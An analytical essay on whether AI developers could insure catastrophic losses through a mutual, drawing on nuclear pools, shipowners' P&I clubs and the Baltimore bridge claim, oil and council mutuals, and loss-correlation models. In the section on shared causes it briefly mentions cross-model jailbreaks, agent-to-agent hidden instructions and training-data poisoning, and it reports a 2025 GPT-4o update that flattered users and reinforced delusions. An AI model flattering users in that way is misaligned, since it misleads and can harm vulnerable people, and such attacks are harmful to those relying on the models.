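Soon after the Three Mile Island accident, reactor owners also set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in Atlanta to inspect one another's plants. It opened with a yearly budget of $11 million, according to Reason's *Insuring Nuclear Safety*. INPO writes safety standards, sends experienced engineers to examine plants, and collects and shares good practice. NEIL requires its members to join, so an owner that left INPO would also lose the only insurer that sells the on-site cover the NRC demands.

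INPO keeps its criticisms private. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) attributes INPO's influence to harsh peer reviews and the personal involvement of every American nuclear company's chief executive. An executive whose plant does badly is embarrassed in front of the peers whose opinion matters most to him.

Joseph Rees's 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other* studies the institute. Its title refers to the owners' belief that one company's accident could ruin them all. In one case that Trout takes from the book, a utility ignored INPO's warnings. INPO then took the unusual step of sharing them with the company's board and the NRC, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. Peer pressure had failed until INPO involved people with formal power over the executives. Trout accordingly lists the constant threat of government action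 among the reasons for INPO's success, along with peer pressure and the industry's fragile public reputation.

The blogger Jack Devanney gives the law more credit, arguing that Three Mile Island made owners realise that Price-Anderson had turned them into one another's insurers, and so led them to create INPO. The timing only partly supports him. Owners had shared liability since the mid-1970s but created INPO only after the accident, which cost them nothing through the second layer. Fear of losing public support, and with it permission to operate, explains the change at least as well.

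American reactors ran about 60 percent of the time in the year after the accident and over 90 percent in the three years before 2010. Claims Journal links the improvement to INPO, but the NRC also tightened its rules in those years, and every plant belonged to INPO, so there are no non-members to compare. Running time also measures reliability, which is only partly related to the chance of a meltdown. The economists Wolak and Taylor, who compared nuclear power with finance, credit INPO with thorough monitoring and strong incentives to reduce risk, but they caution that some methods cannot or should not be transferred between industries.

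### Which conditions AI developers share

| Condition | Reactor owners | Frontier AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Number sharing a loss | 95 reactors | Perhaps five companies |
| Technology | Two basic reactor types, at fixed sites | Models that developers replace within months |
| Ability to pass on costs | Strong where regulators set electricity prices | Depends on competition |
| Licence to operate | Required, and the NRC can withdraw it | No American agency issues one |
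| Maximum liability for one accident | About $16.3 billion | None |
| Effect of one company's accident on the others | Severe | Probably severe |
| Record of very large claims | Almost none | None |

To raise the $15 billion in the second layer, five developers would have to pay $3 billion each, about 19 times the charge on one reactor. The largest could pay that. If one of the five didn't, a fifth of the money would be missing, whereas an unpaid charge on one reactor would reduce the nuclear layer by about 1 percent.

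Reactor owners were also unusually safe debtors when the system began, because regulators let electric utilities charge prices that covered their reasonable costs. Brock notes in a comment on the NRC's financial rules that every current licensee qualified financially for its first licence because it was such a utility. Some reactors now belong to companies that sell power at market prices, which helps explain why NEIL requires good credit or security. An AI developer that raised its prices to pay for a rival's accident could lose customers to a company outside the scheme.

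Utilities in different regions also had little reason to hide safety methods from one another, because they seldom competed for the same households. AI developers compete worldwide, and sharing a safeguard may reveal how a model works.

Licensing enforces all the other arrangements. A reactor owner that refused to buy ANI's policy or pay its share of a call would risk losing the right to run a plant worth billions of dollars. Congress could create a similar penalty for AI developers without copying the rest of the nuclear system, but it would have to decide which models needed a licence, and it could not stop a foreign developer from offering its model for download.

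Developers share the strongest motive that Rees found among reactor owners, the fear that one company's accident would hurt them all. Reactor owners had the same reason to cooperate before 1979, but they acted on it only after the accident that year.

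## The experience of shipowners, oil companies and local councils

Reactor owners have never had to pay a call for a rival's accident. Shipowners have shared one another's liabilities since 1855, and their insurers are now paying the largest marine liability insurance claim in history. Oil companies, American manufacturers and British councils have also founded their own insurers. These cases differ in who the members were, what the insurer covered, where its capital came from and what happened after a large loss.

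### The shipowners' clubs

A shipowner may have to pay for an oil spill, an injured sailor or a damaged pier. Owners and charterers, who hire ships, insure these liabilities through protection and indemnity clubs, which are non-profit mutuals. Twelve clubs form the International Group, which insures about 90 percent of the world's ocean-going tonnage. *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners* (Afroze, 2026) proposes industry pools for AI modeled on these clubs.

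A club can be small enough for its members to know one another. Britannia P&I had 249 members with 4,089 ships in February 2025, according to its *Annual Report and Financial Statements* (2025).

Members supply the capital. They pay premiums, known as calls, and a club can demand a supplementary call if a year goes badly. The broker Georg Duncker's *P&I Report 2025/26* (2026) lists supplementary calls by club. The American Club expected to need none for 2022/23 but later charged members an extra 35 percent, after an extra 40 percent for the year before. The Japanese club planned 40 percent for 2021/22 and charged 65. Regulators let clubs count some of the supplementary calls they could make as capital. This adds 50 percent to the solvency ratio of the Shipowners' Club (2026), the most the rules allow.

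The clubs also have savings. Their combined free reserves, or surplus, reached a record of almost $6.8 billion in 2026, according to Gallagher's *P&I Mid-Year Review 2026* (2026). They lost about $250 million on underwriting in 2025/26 but made about $1.1 billion on investments.

#### Following a $4 billion claim

If a ship caused $4 billion of damage in the 2026/27 insurance year, the layers described by the UK P&I Club (2025) would divide the bill as follows.

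| Part of the claim | Amount | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| First $10 million | $10 million | The shipowner's own club |
| $10 million to $100 million | $90 million | All 12 clubs, through their shared pool |
| $100 million to $2.35 billion | $2.25 billion | Commercial reinsurers, after the clubs pay up to $103.6 million |
| $2.35 billion to $3.35 billion | $1 billion | Commercial reinsurers, under a separate contract named the collective overspill |
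| Above $3.35 billion | $650 million | All 12 clubs, which may charge their members an overspill call |

The clubs pay most of their pool share through Hydra, a Bermuda reinsurer they own together. Each club has its own account inside Hydra, and one club's creditors cannot reach another's money. According to the International Group of P&I Clubs' *2025/26 Pool and GXL Reinsurance contract structure*, Hydra lets the clubs keep premiums they would otherwise pay to commercial reinsurers. Hydra also pays the $103.6 million in the table, an annual deductible that an earlier claim might already have used up.

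The pool gives a club some reason to prevent large claims. The American Club's *International Group of P&I Associations* describes an older version of the pool, in which each club's share of the lower part depended on its tonnage, premiums and claims record. In the upper part, between $50 million and $100 million, the claiming club paid 7.5 percent alone, up to $3.75 million, and the other clubs shared the rest.

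For a claim of $3.35 billion, the clubs would pay at most about $204 million and reinsurers would pay the rest, about 94 percent. Shipowners share the cost of ordinary claims among themselves and buy catastrophe cover from reinsurers, most of which have shareholders. An AI mutual could copy the pool fairly easily, but it could not yet buy reinsurance on this scale.

#### The overspill call

Above $3.35 billion, the clubs must again cover claims themselves, by making an "overspill call" on their members, which they have never done. The Shipowners' Club's *The overspill limit* explains that a member's contribution cannot exceed 2.5 percent of the property damage limit that a 1976 shipping convention assigns to each of its ships. For a ship of 100,000 gross tons, that limit is about 12.6 million special drawing rights, a unit based on several currencies, so the owner would owe at most about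 $430,000 toward another member's disaster. If every member contributed up to its cap, the clubs could cover claims of up to roughly $8.5 billion.

The actual bill for the $4 billion claim would be much smaller. The clubs insured about 1.48 billion gross tons of owned ships in 2024/25, so $650 million comes to 44 cents a ton. If the clubs divided the $650 million by tonnage alone, the owner of that 100,000-ton ship would pay about $44,000.

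Members might still refuse to pay. The other clubs then pay only in proportion to what the claiming club collects, according to Lockton's *Baltimore bridge collapse* (2026). If that club collected 80 percent of its share, the others would owe 80 percent of theirs, and the $650 million call would raise $520 million. Clubs can also pay from their reserves instead of charging members. Gard, which had $1.57 billion of reserves at the end of 2024, could do this more easily than the American Club, which had $47 million.

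#### The Baltimore bridge

On 26 March 2024 the container ship Dali lost power and hit the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore. The bridge collapsed, killing six workers. Britannia insured the ship's liability.

Insurers first estimated the cost of the Baltimore bridge collapse at $1.5 billion, according to Howden Re's *The Baltimore Bridge settlement*, and the figure has since passed $2.8 billion. The ship's owner and operator agreed to pay the federal government $102 million in October 2024. Maryland settled for $2.25 billion on 12 May 2026, according to the state Attorney General's *Attorney General Brown Announces Final Settlement with Owners and Operators* (2026). Baltimore city, Baltimore County and businesses that lost trade still have claims. In June a federal trial began over whether an 1851 law lets the shipowner limit what it owes.

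The layers were slightly lower in 2024, with the main reinsurance ending at $2.1 billion. (Lockton gives $2.35 billion for that year, but this does not fit Britannia's accounts or the amount of cover that remains.) A claim of $2.8 billion divides like this:

- Britannia pays the first $10 million.
- The 12 clubs share the next $90 million.
- The main reinsurance covers $2 billion, less up to $107 million that Hydra pays.
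- The collective overspill contract, which no claim had reached before, covers $700 million.

The clubs therefore bear at most about $207 million, or 7 percent. About $300 million of the overspill cover is left, and Gallagher expects the claim to grow. If it passed $3.1 billion, the clubs would have to pay the excess from their reserves or make their first overspill call.

*MV Dali pushes P&I market into uncharted overspill territory* (Rosanes) reports that one reinsurer initially refused to pay $180 million, so the clubs paid it until the reinsurer agreed to cover the claim. The clubs could easily afford to wait because the sum was less than 3 percent of their reserves. A new AI mutual with only one year's premiums in the bank might not be able to wait, and its members would then face calls for extra premiums over a dispute that had nothing to do with them.

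Britannia came through surprisingly well. The claim is more than five times its reserves, yet the reserves fell by only $9.8 million in the year to February 2025, to $540.1 million. Claims and expenses came to $1.38 for every dollar of premium after reinsurance. The bridge contributed to this, as did an unusually high number of claims between $1 million and $10 million, a poor year in the shared pool and a disputed tax bill. Investment income of $76.7 million covered most of the underwriting loss.

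S&P cut Britannia's credit rating from A to A-, citing its underwriting results. The board had already decided to seek only moderate premium increases, and it still returned $30 million to members who renewed. According to the chairman, the board had reaffirmed that mutuality should "take precedence over an external rating". Britannia's members did not exhaust the club's funds, but its board was willing to accept a lower rating in return for cheaper cover. Trout wants a rating rule to guard against this kind of pressure.

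Members have also paid through the price of reinsurance. The rate for container ships rose 42 percent, from 72 cents a ton in 2024/25 to $1.02 in 2026/27, according to Gard's *Reinsurance arrangements for the 2026 policy year* (2025) and Georg Duncker. The rate for crude oil tankers fell slightly over the same period. The owner of a 100,000-ton container ship now pays about $30,000 a year more, partly because of the accident. Lockton advises owners to budget for a further rise of 15 to 20 percent in 2027.

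#### Why the clubs withdrew cover in the Gulf

At the start of March 2026, during the war between the United States, Israel and Iran, several clubs gave three days' notice that they were cancelling some war-risk cover in the Persian Gulf because their reinsurers had cancelled first. Mertens (2026), in *Notice of Cancellation in respect of non-mutual War Risk Business*, told members of the West of England club that its reinsurers had given it notice. The notices of seven clubs gave the same reason, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Insurance clubs halt ship war risk cover in Persian Gulf* (2026). Schuler (2026), in *Gulf War Risk Insurance Pulled as Reinsurers Exit*, explains that clubs must follow such cancellations to keep their cover in line with their reinsurance.

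The reinsurers' decision did not affect the clubs' main cover, the mutual cover of ordinary shipowners. The cancellations applied to charterers, to owners who pay a fixed premium and cannot receive calls, and to extra covers that the clubs do not pool. S&P Global describes these as war risks that members of the International Group cannot share. Allen's statement in his CSIS paper that war-risk cover "was removed for the strait" is therefore too broad. Lloyd's List called the move largely technical. Other insurers still sold war cover, at prices at least 50 percent higher, and the clubs arranged replacement cover that customers could buy.

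An AI mutual can learn from the difference between the two kinds of cover. When a club's cover was not backed by a pool, it lasted only until reinsurers withdrew their support. Reinsurers forced cancellations again later in 2026, this time for the Red Sea and Indian Ocean, according to Insurance Day's *Reinsurers impose second round of war risk cancellations on P&I clubs*.

Pooling can fill gaps that reinsurers leave. In 2022 reinsurers put yearly limits on what they would pay for the largest claims from malicious cyberattacks, COVID-19 and other new pandemics. The clubs agreed to pool any shortfall, so shipowners lost no cover. But pooling has limits. Reinsurers exclude war risks in Russian and Ukrainian waters from the extra war cover that the clubs buy for their members, and the group has bought only $125 million of replacement cover for those waters for 2026/27.

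### Oil Insurance Limited

Sixteen oil companies founded Oil Insurance Limited (OIL) in Bermuda in 1972. A blowout off Santa Barbara in 1969 and several refinery accidents had made commercial insurers reluctant to cover the companies. OIL, which now operates as Everen, mainly pays for damage to members' refineries, platforms and pipelines. It also covers the cost of regaining control of a well and liability for sudden pollution.

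OIL recovers the claims it pays by spreading each year's losses over its members' premiums for the next five years. Each member's share depends mainly on the value of its assets. If claims came to $1 billion in one year, a company with a 2 percent share would repay $20 million, or $4 million a year. If it left after two payments, OIL would charge it the remaining $12 million. The exit charge stops a company from enjoying cover for years and then avoiding its share of the losses by leaving just after another member's disaster.

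The formula weakens members' incentive to be careful. If that company lost a $250 million platform, it would repay only 2 percent of its own loss, or $5 million. But members with large deductibles still have good reason to prevent accidents, and a company whose platform burns also loses production.

Hurricanes Katrina and Rita struck the Gulf of Mexico within a month of each other in 2005. For any one event, OIL's policies then paid up to $250 million to each member and up to $1 billion to all members together. Claims from Katrina exceeded $1 billion, so members received only part of what they had claimed. If valid claims had totaled $1.6 billion, for example, each member would have received 62.5 cents on the dollar. OIL survived because its members had agreed to the $1 billion limit in advance.

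Premiums then rose steeply under the five-year formula. Companies with no property in the Gulf had to help pay for hurricane damage, and some left despite the exit charge. Membership shrank in the following years, partly because oil companies merged. OIL halved its limit for a single event to $500 million for 2006 and later charged most of the cost of Atlantic storms to the members exposed to them. Members were more willing to share the cost of fires and blowouts, which could happen to any of them, than the cost of storms that always threatened the same few companies.

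In 2006 OIL also raised about $600 million by selling perpetual preference shares to outside investors, who received a fixed dividend but no control. This is the clearest example in this section of a member-owned insurer raising outside capital after a disaster. Investors had good reason to trust OIL, which had more than 30 years of history, large and solvent members, and a contractual right to collect its losses from them. Five AI developers could adopt the same kind of contract immediately, but they would need time to build a similar record.

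### The liability insurance shortage of 1985 and 1986

In the mid-1980s American businesses could not buy enough liability insurance. General liability premiums roughly tripled between 1984 and 1986. Insurers also cut coverage limits, excluded pollution, and refused to cover some towns, day-care centres and midwives at any price.

Scholars disagree about the cause. George Priest of Yale blamed courts for making companies liable for a wider range of injuries, which made claims harder to predict. The economist Ralph Winter put more weight on insurers' loss of capital. In his account, they could not replace it quickly, so they had to sell less cover at higher prices. Insurers had also charged too little when high interest rates let them earn a lot by investing premiums. If Winter was right, insurers with shareholders were also slow to rebuild their capital, a problem that Drexler and King later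 found to be worse among mutuals.

Large companies responded by forming insurers that they owned jointly. With help from the broker Marsh & McLennan and the bank J.P. Morgan, 34 of them founded ACE in 1985 to cover losses above the first $100 million. The next year, 68 companies founded XL, which filled much of the gap below ACE's coverage. The founders supplied the capital by buying shares, and at first only shareholders could buy policies. ACE and XL were legally stock companies, but they worked much like group captives because their customers owned them.

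They also redesigned the policy. Under an ordinary occurrence policy, people injured over many years by one product can claim on every policy the manufacturer held in that time. The new wording, called the Bermuda Form, gathers related injuries into a single occurrence and assigns it to the policy in force when the company reports it. ACE or XL would owe one policy limit instead of 10 or 20. An AI mutual would also have to decide whether one policy or several should cover a faulty model that harmed people over several years.

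#### Why ACE and XL changed form

XL sold shares to the public in 1991 and ACE in 1993, without any disaster forcing them to. The shortage had ended and commercial insurers were again offering cheaper cover, so the founders needed their own insurers less urgently. They also had money tied up in shares that were hard to sell, and a stock market listing made selling them easier.

The insurers needed to change as well. Excess liability was a small market with few customers, and occasional huge claims made its results erratic. To put their capital to better use, ACE and XL had to sell other kinds of insurance to companies that did not want to become owners. They converted after doing well, much like the well-funded life insurers that Carson and colleagues studied. Their stock market listings were later valuable after large losses, when ACE sold shares in 2001 and XL in 2005.

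ACE bought Chubb in 2016 and took its name, and the French insurer AXA bought XL in 2018. Both were involved in the Baltimore bridge loss, Chubb as the bridge's insurer and AXA XL as leader of the group of reinsurers behind the shipowners' clubs. Customers founded ACE and XL because nobody would sell them liability insurance, and within a decade both were ordinary commercial insurers. AI developers might need a mutual for only a few years, until outside insurers learned to price the risk.

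### Municipal Mutual

British local authorities founded Municipal Mutual Insurance in 1903 to get cheaper fire cover. It eventually insured most councils in the country for property damage, injuries to employees and harm to the public. Its capital came from premiums it had kept. Heavy losses around 1990 left it with less capital than regulators required, and it had no shares to sell to raise more. It stopped selling insurance in September 1992, and the Swiss insurer Zurich took over its continuing council business the next year.

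Many of the old policies were occurrence policies, so Municipal Mutual still had to pay for harm done decades earlier. Its managers expected to have enough money. In case they were wrong, the councils agreed to a scheme of arrangement, which is a court-approved deal between a company and its creditors. Under the scheme, which took effect in 1994, councils would keep receiving full payment for their claims, but would have to return some of it if Municipal Mutual looked likely to run out of money.

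#### Claims from another generation

Mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, often appears 30 to 50 years after a person breathes in the fibres. Municipal Mutual argued that some of its policies covered only disease that developed while they were in force, but in 2012 the UK Supreme Court ruled that the employer's insurer at the time of exposure had to pay. Municipal Mutual could therefore face a claim in 2015 from a school caretaker who handled asbestos in 1975. It also paid claims from adults who had suffered abuse in council children's homes decades earlier.

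In November 2012, 20 years after Municipal Mutual had stopped selling insurance, its directors activated the scheme. The administrators first required each council to return 15 percent of what the insurer had paid it since 1993, after a small exemption, and raised this to 25 percent in 2016. A council that had received £2 million above the exemption had to return £300,000 and then another £200,000. The insurer would also pay only 75 percent of later claims, so a council that owed an injured worker £100,000 had to pay £25,000 itself.

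The councils had no way to avoid these costs. Some had not existed when Municipal Mutual sold the policies but had inherited the liabilities of abolished authorities. Residents who paid council tax in 2016 were covering a shortfall on insurance for which their predecessors had paid too little in the 1970s, because nobody had foreseen the claims.

The arrangement worked fairly well for the victims because councils are permanent, can raise taxes and still owed the damages however much their insurer paid. AI companies can merge or close, so an AI mutual that sold occurrence policies and then closed might send a demand 20 years later to members that no longer existed. Claims-made policies would spare the mutual those late claims, but they would leave a developer uninsured if a victim sued after the cover had ended.

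### What happened to each insurer

| | Shipowners' clubs | Oil Insurance Limited | ACE and XL | Municipal Mutual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Thousands of shipowners and charterers | Oil and energy companies | Large companies in many industries | Most UK councils |
| Main cover | Liability | Members' own property, and sudden pollution | Liability above other insurers' layers | Property and liability |
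| Capital | Reserves, supplementary calls and reinsurance | Reserves, premiums that repay past losses, and preference shares | Founders' share purchases, then the stock market | Retained premiums |
| Effect of a large loss | Reinsurers bear about 93 percent of the Dali claim; container ships pay more | Premiums rose, some members left and limits fell | After listing, they sold new shares | It closed, then reclaimed money from members |
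| Form today | Mutual | Mutual | Parts of listed groups | Pays old claims only |

The shipowners' clubs are the strongest precedent for paying a large liability claim, but they spread it across thousands of members and reinsurers that want the business. OIL shows that fewer, larger companies can cover one another's losses under a strict contract. But it mostly covers property, and it capped its total payment for a single event well below what its members lost. Neither the clubs nor OIL has had to pay several billion dollars of liability with little help from reinsurers, as an AI mutual might.

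#### Survivors as evidence

The mutuals that people cite as precedents are mostly those that lasted. Some that struggled have merged into stronger ones. The International Group had 13 clubs until a merger created NorthStandard, and the UK Club plans to merge with another insurer, the TT Club, by February 2027. A merger may reflect ambition or weakness, but either way the members keep their cover and there is one fewer mutual.

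The bias can be large for rare losses. If 100 mutuals each had a 1 in 100 chance every year of a loss that they could not pay, about 60 would still exist after 50 years, and none of those would ever have failed to pay a claim. Anyone who studied only the survivors would conclude that the design was safe, although about 40 mutuals had been ruined. The bias matters most for NEIL, which has never faced a second Three Mile Island, and less for the clubs, because they are paying for a real disaster.

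An insurer's survival as a mutual also doesn't show that it paid its claims. ACE and XL kept paying after they gave up customer ownership, while Municipal Mutual remained a mutual but left its members with a quarter of the bill. A fair test would follow every insurer that customers founded in the same period, such as all the groups that American businesses formed during the liability shortage, and count how many paid their claims in full. Until someone does this for insurers with a few large members, the famous cases can show only that such a mutual is possible, not how often one would fail.

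## Can a handful of AI developers pool catastrophic losses?

A mutual of five AI developers would have far less reinsurance than the shipowners' clubs, which have thousands of members. The benefit of pooling would depend mainly on how often several developers had disasters at the same time.

### Five members and one $2 billion fund

Take five hypothetical developers. Each has a 1 percent chance every year of causing a $2 billion loss, so together they lose $100 million a year on average. If the losses have separate causes, the chance of at least one in a given year is:

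1 − 0.99⁵ = 4.9%

The chance that two or more of the five developers have a loss in the same year is about 0.1 percent. A $2 billion fund that members refill after each claim would therefore meet every claim in about 99.9 percent of years. The five would need $10 billion if each instead held enough to pay its own $2 billion loss. If holding idle money costs 4 percentage points a year, the pool saves them $320 million a year, or $64 million each.

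Now suppose a single cause, again with a 1 percent yearly chance, strikes all five at once. The mutual would owe either $10 billion or nothing, so it needs $10 billion to give the same protection, and pooling saves no capital.

The actual risk could lie in between. In a mixed case, a common shock has a 0.5 percent chance each year of hitting all five developers. Each developer also has about a 0.5 percent chance of a separate loss, which keeps its total risk at 1 percent.

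| | Separate causes | Mixed | One common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of at least one claim | 4.9% | 3.0% | 1% |
| Yearly chance of two or more claims | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% |
| Fund needed to meet every claim in 99.9% of years | $2 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Share of all claims, by value, that a $2 billion fund pays | 98% | 60% | 20% |

In the mixed case, the $2 billion fund falls short in only about one year in 190. But about half of all the money members ever owe falls due in those years, and in a common shock the fund pays 20 cents of each dollar owed.

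Pooling still has some value in the mixed case. The $2 billion fund would pay 60 percent of the five developers' claims, compared with 20 percent if each kept its own $400 million. But the fund would not give them 99.9 percent protection. That would take the full $10 billion if any common cause of loss had a yearly chance above 1 in 1,000, and nobody can estimate the chance of an AI disaster that precisely.

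### Causes that developers share

Trout and colleagues list several ways one event could cause losses across the AI industry. Researchers have demonstrated prompts that defeat the safeguards of many models, and hidden instructions that spread from one AI agent to another. They have also found weaknesses in the Model Context Protocol, a standard that many agents use to connect to other software. An attacker could corrupt training data that several developers use. A court ruling or a new law could also expand every developer's liability at once.

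Developers share suppliers as well. Amazon, Microsoft and Google provide roughly 60 percent of the cloud computing that AI agents run on. A long outage at one of them could take several developers' models offline together. But most of the damage would be lost business, and developers' contracts usually limit what customers can recover for that.

A weakness shared by several models does not always cause losses for all their developers. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon needs only one model, so even if the same trick worked on all five, the victims might have a claim against only one developer. A self-spreading attack on agents that use different companies' models would be a better example of a common shock. So would a legal ruling, because it could apply to harm that all the developers had already caused.

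Danger can also rise across the industry without any fault in the models. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. If rivals build models with the same ability, each developer's chance of a disaster rises at about the same time. The disasters might still happen separately, but a mutual that set its premiums a year earlier would be charging all its members too little.

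### Evidence for separate causes

Developers' safeguards differ a great deal. Trout and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers tried to extract copyrighted books from models of similar age and ability. The results varied widely between companies, apparently because their safeguards differed. A weakness in one company's filters would not necessarily exist in another's.

None of the industry-wide attacks on their list has lasted long or caused a major loss, whereas asbestos claims built up for decades. Security researchers found most of the known flaws before criminals exploited them at scale, and companies rebuild much of the technology every few months, which removes old weaknesses.

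The experience of cyber insurers, whose customers run the same software, is also fairly encouraging. In 2017, the WannaCry attack cost insurers about $60 million and NotPetya cost them about $3 billion. Even so, claims on American cyber policies that year came to only 32.4 percent of premiums, according to figures in Trout's article. Between 2015 and 2017, only about 5 percent of the insurers that write the most complex policies paid out more than they collected. But these insurers had far more than five customers and sold policies with low limits.

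This evidence makes the mixed case the most plausible of the three for developers, though the size of the common shock is still a guess. Developers' past accidents have mostly been separate, and the weaknesses they share have not yet caused a large loss.

### Deployers are many but depend on the same models

In 2025 OpenAI changed its GPT-4o model to make it more agreeable, then withdrew the change a week later because the updated model flattered users and reinforced some people's delusions. The fault affected businesses that had built products on GPT-4o, but not Google's or Anthropic's models. A fault like this would hit many members of a pool of deployers at once, but only one member of a pool of developers.

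Suppose 1,000 deployers form a mutual, and each has a 1 percent chance every year of a $10 million loss. If the losses are independent, the mutual expects 10 claims a year, and a fund of about $210 million would cover all but the worst year in a thousand. Now suppose 300 members use the same model, which has a 1 in 200 chance each year of a fault that causes a loss at all 300. The mutual would need about $3.1 billion for the same protection, nearly 15 times as much.

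Recruiting more members would not solve this. With 10,000 deployers, the independent losses would require a fund of about $130,000 per member instead of $210,000. But if 30 percent of them still used the same model, covering the common fault would still require about $3 million per member. Most deployments run on three companies' models, so a deployers' pool cannot easily avoid having many members that use the same one.

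Trout and colleagues point out two partial remedies. Most application developers keep a backup model from another supplier, and each supplier offers several kinds of model that fail in different ways. Backups work well when a model goes offline, because the deployer notices and switches. They help much less when a model keeps running but gives bad advice, since the harm may build up for weeks before anybody notices.

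Deployers could instead exclude faults in the underlying model from their pool, as Trout and colleagues recommend for insurers generally. The pool would then work well for ordinary mistakes, such as a badly configured agent. But the 300 deployers in the example would have $3 billion of losses to recover from the developer, whose own policy would pay at most $2 billion.

Catastrophe pools usually reduce shared risk by combining distant regions or different hazards. *Asymptotic Analysis of Optimal Diversification in Catastrophe Risk Pooling* (2025) gives the Caribbean Catastrophe Risk Insurance Facility and African Risk Capacity as examples of pools. Its model assumes independent losses, although the paper notes that climate patterns and economic conditions can still link them. AI developers sell similar products to the same customers worldwide, so they could diversify this way only by sharing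 their risk with reinsurers or other industries.

### When one loss outweighs all the others

A pool can also fail because one loss is far larger than the rest, even if every loss has its own cause. Losses are heavy-tailed if extremely large ones, though rare, account for much of the total. Suppose that a developer's yearly chance of a loss above x billion dollars, where x is at least 2, is:

1% × (2/x)ᵃ

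A smaller value of a means a heavier tail. Suppose five developers agree to split every loss equally, without policy limits. Each would pay more than $2 billion if the total passed $10 billion. The table includes only the simplest way for that to happen, a single loss above $10 billion.

| Value of a | Chance that a given developer loses over $10 billion | Chance that each pool member pays over $2 billion |
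|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.04% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 0.45% | 2.2% |

Without pooling, each developer has a 1 percent chance of paying more than $2 billion. When a is 2, pooling cuts that chance to about 0.2 percent. When a is 1, pooling makes no difference, and when a is 0.5 it more than doubles the chance, because each member takes on a share of four other companies' enormous losses.

When the tail index of a Pareto distribution is 1 or below, the average loss is infinite because larger losses become rarer too slowly for the average to settle at any figure. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) proves that companies with independent losses of this kind gain nothing by sharing them, whereas companies whose losses have a finite average prefer to share. The result for infinite-average losses can change if companies can pass them to outsiders who do not already carry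 such risks.

Ibragimov, Jaffee and Walden (2009) showed in *Nondiversification Traps in Catastrophe Insurance Markets* that insurers may rationally decline to pool heavy-tailed risks even when the industry has enough capital to carry them. Taking on a few such risks may increase an insurer's chance of ruin, and pooling helps only when many insurers take part, so each has reason to stay out unless the others join. A central agency could solve this by bringing them all in together. The compulsory insurance that Trout proposes would do the same for AI developers, but five companies may be too few for pooling to help.

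Heavy-tailed losses also cause problems for the rule that insurers hold enough capital to cover losses in all but one year in 200. *Cyber Loss Model Risk Translates to Premium Mispricing and Risk Sensitivity* (2022) notes that, for heavy-tailed cyber losses, the rule can require more capital for a combined portfolio than for its parts separately. For example, a developer with a 1 in 300 yearly chance of a $2 billion loss needs no capital under the rule. Five such developers together have about a 1 in 60 chance of at least one loss, so their mutual needs $2 billion. The mutual looks more expensive, but victims are much better protected, because otherwise nobody would have set money aside.

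#### Whether AI losses are heavy-tailed

Trout and colleagues see signs that the tail is getting heavier. By their index, AI incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025 while use grew by about 350 percent a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80 percent over the period, but the worst incidents became more serious. They warn that the data are noisy and cover too short a period for strong conclusions. The data cannot show whether a is 2 or 0.5, because that depends on disasters that have not happened.

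Real losses also have a maximum, and a policy limit caps what the insurer pays. If the mutual never pays a member more than $2 billion, its main problem is several members claiming at once, as in the five-member example. The developer, its victims or the state would bear any loss above the limit.

### Could members pay when the mutual needed them?

A mutual that relies on calls faces a second correlation, between its claims and its members' ability to pay. A disaster might drive customers away from AI in general and bring down every developer's share price. Bankers use the term wrong-way risk for cases like this, where a debtor's finances weaken just as it owes more.

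Trout's 2025 figures are a poor guide to how much members could now pay. He put Anthropic's annual revenue at about $2 billion and its value at about $60 billion. Citing an amended filing, Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the company took in $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. On 19 November it listed on Nasdaq and raised $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Added to the $131 billion that Mowshowitz counted in October, that makes more than $200 billion before fees and recent spending, about ten times the $20 billion liability in Trout's test.

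OpenAI was in a weaker position in its latest known accounts. In 2025 it had revenue of $13.07 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Those figures come from audited accounts that the journalist Ed Zitron obtained, not from a public filing. OpenAI would probably have to raise money from investors to pay a very large call.

Investors' willingness to pay can change quickly. Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026) mentions fears of an AI bubble even as the company listed. *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the shares opened at $111.50, 34 percent above the offer price, and briefly valued Anthropic at more than $2 trillion. The valuation rose by about half a trillion dollars between the offer price and the first trades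 with no change in the business, and prices could fall as fast after an AI disaster.

Revenue could also fall while many costs stayed fixed. Anthropic spent about $17.5 billion in the third quarter and had an operating loss of $567 million. If its revenue had halved and its costs had not changed, it would have lost about $9 billion. It could not easily cut those costs, because it has signed commitments of about $895 billion, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. With more than $200 billion, it could bear losses at that rate for over five years and still pay a call of a few billion dollars.

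Likely members of a mutual also depend on one another for income. Anthropic has committed to spend about $121 billion on Google's cloud, and close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion of costs in 2025 went to Microsoft. If a disaster bankrupted Anthropic, Google could lose one of its largest cloud customers while also having to help pay Anthropic's victims through the mutual.

Financially weaker members would cause the more immediate problem. Suppose a common fault leads three of the five members to claim $2 billion each. The mutual has no fund yet, so it calls $1.2 billion from every member, the most their contracts allow. The three large members pay in full, but the two smaller ones can raise only $200 million each. The mutual collects $4 billion for $6 billion of claims and pays 67 cents on the dollar. A fund built up beforehand, or letters of credit, would avoid this shortfall.

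### Losses of $2 billion, $20 billion and $100 billion

Suppose one of the five members caused a loss equal to Trout's minimum policy, his $20 billion ceiling for commercial insurance, or the $100 billion scenario in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. A mutual with a $2 billion policy limit would divide the loss as follows.

| Damage | The mutual pays | Left for the developer and others | Each member's share if all five split the whole loss |
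|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | $2 billion | Nothing | $400 million |
| $20 billion | $2 billion | $18 billion | $4 billion |
| $100 billion | $2 billion | $98 billion | $20 billion |

Who bears the other $18 billion of the $20 billion loss depends on which company caused it. Anthropic could pay it from cash. A company like Mistral, with revenue of about $30 million a year when Trout wrote, would go bankrupt and leave the victims to bear most of the loss.

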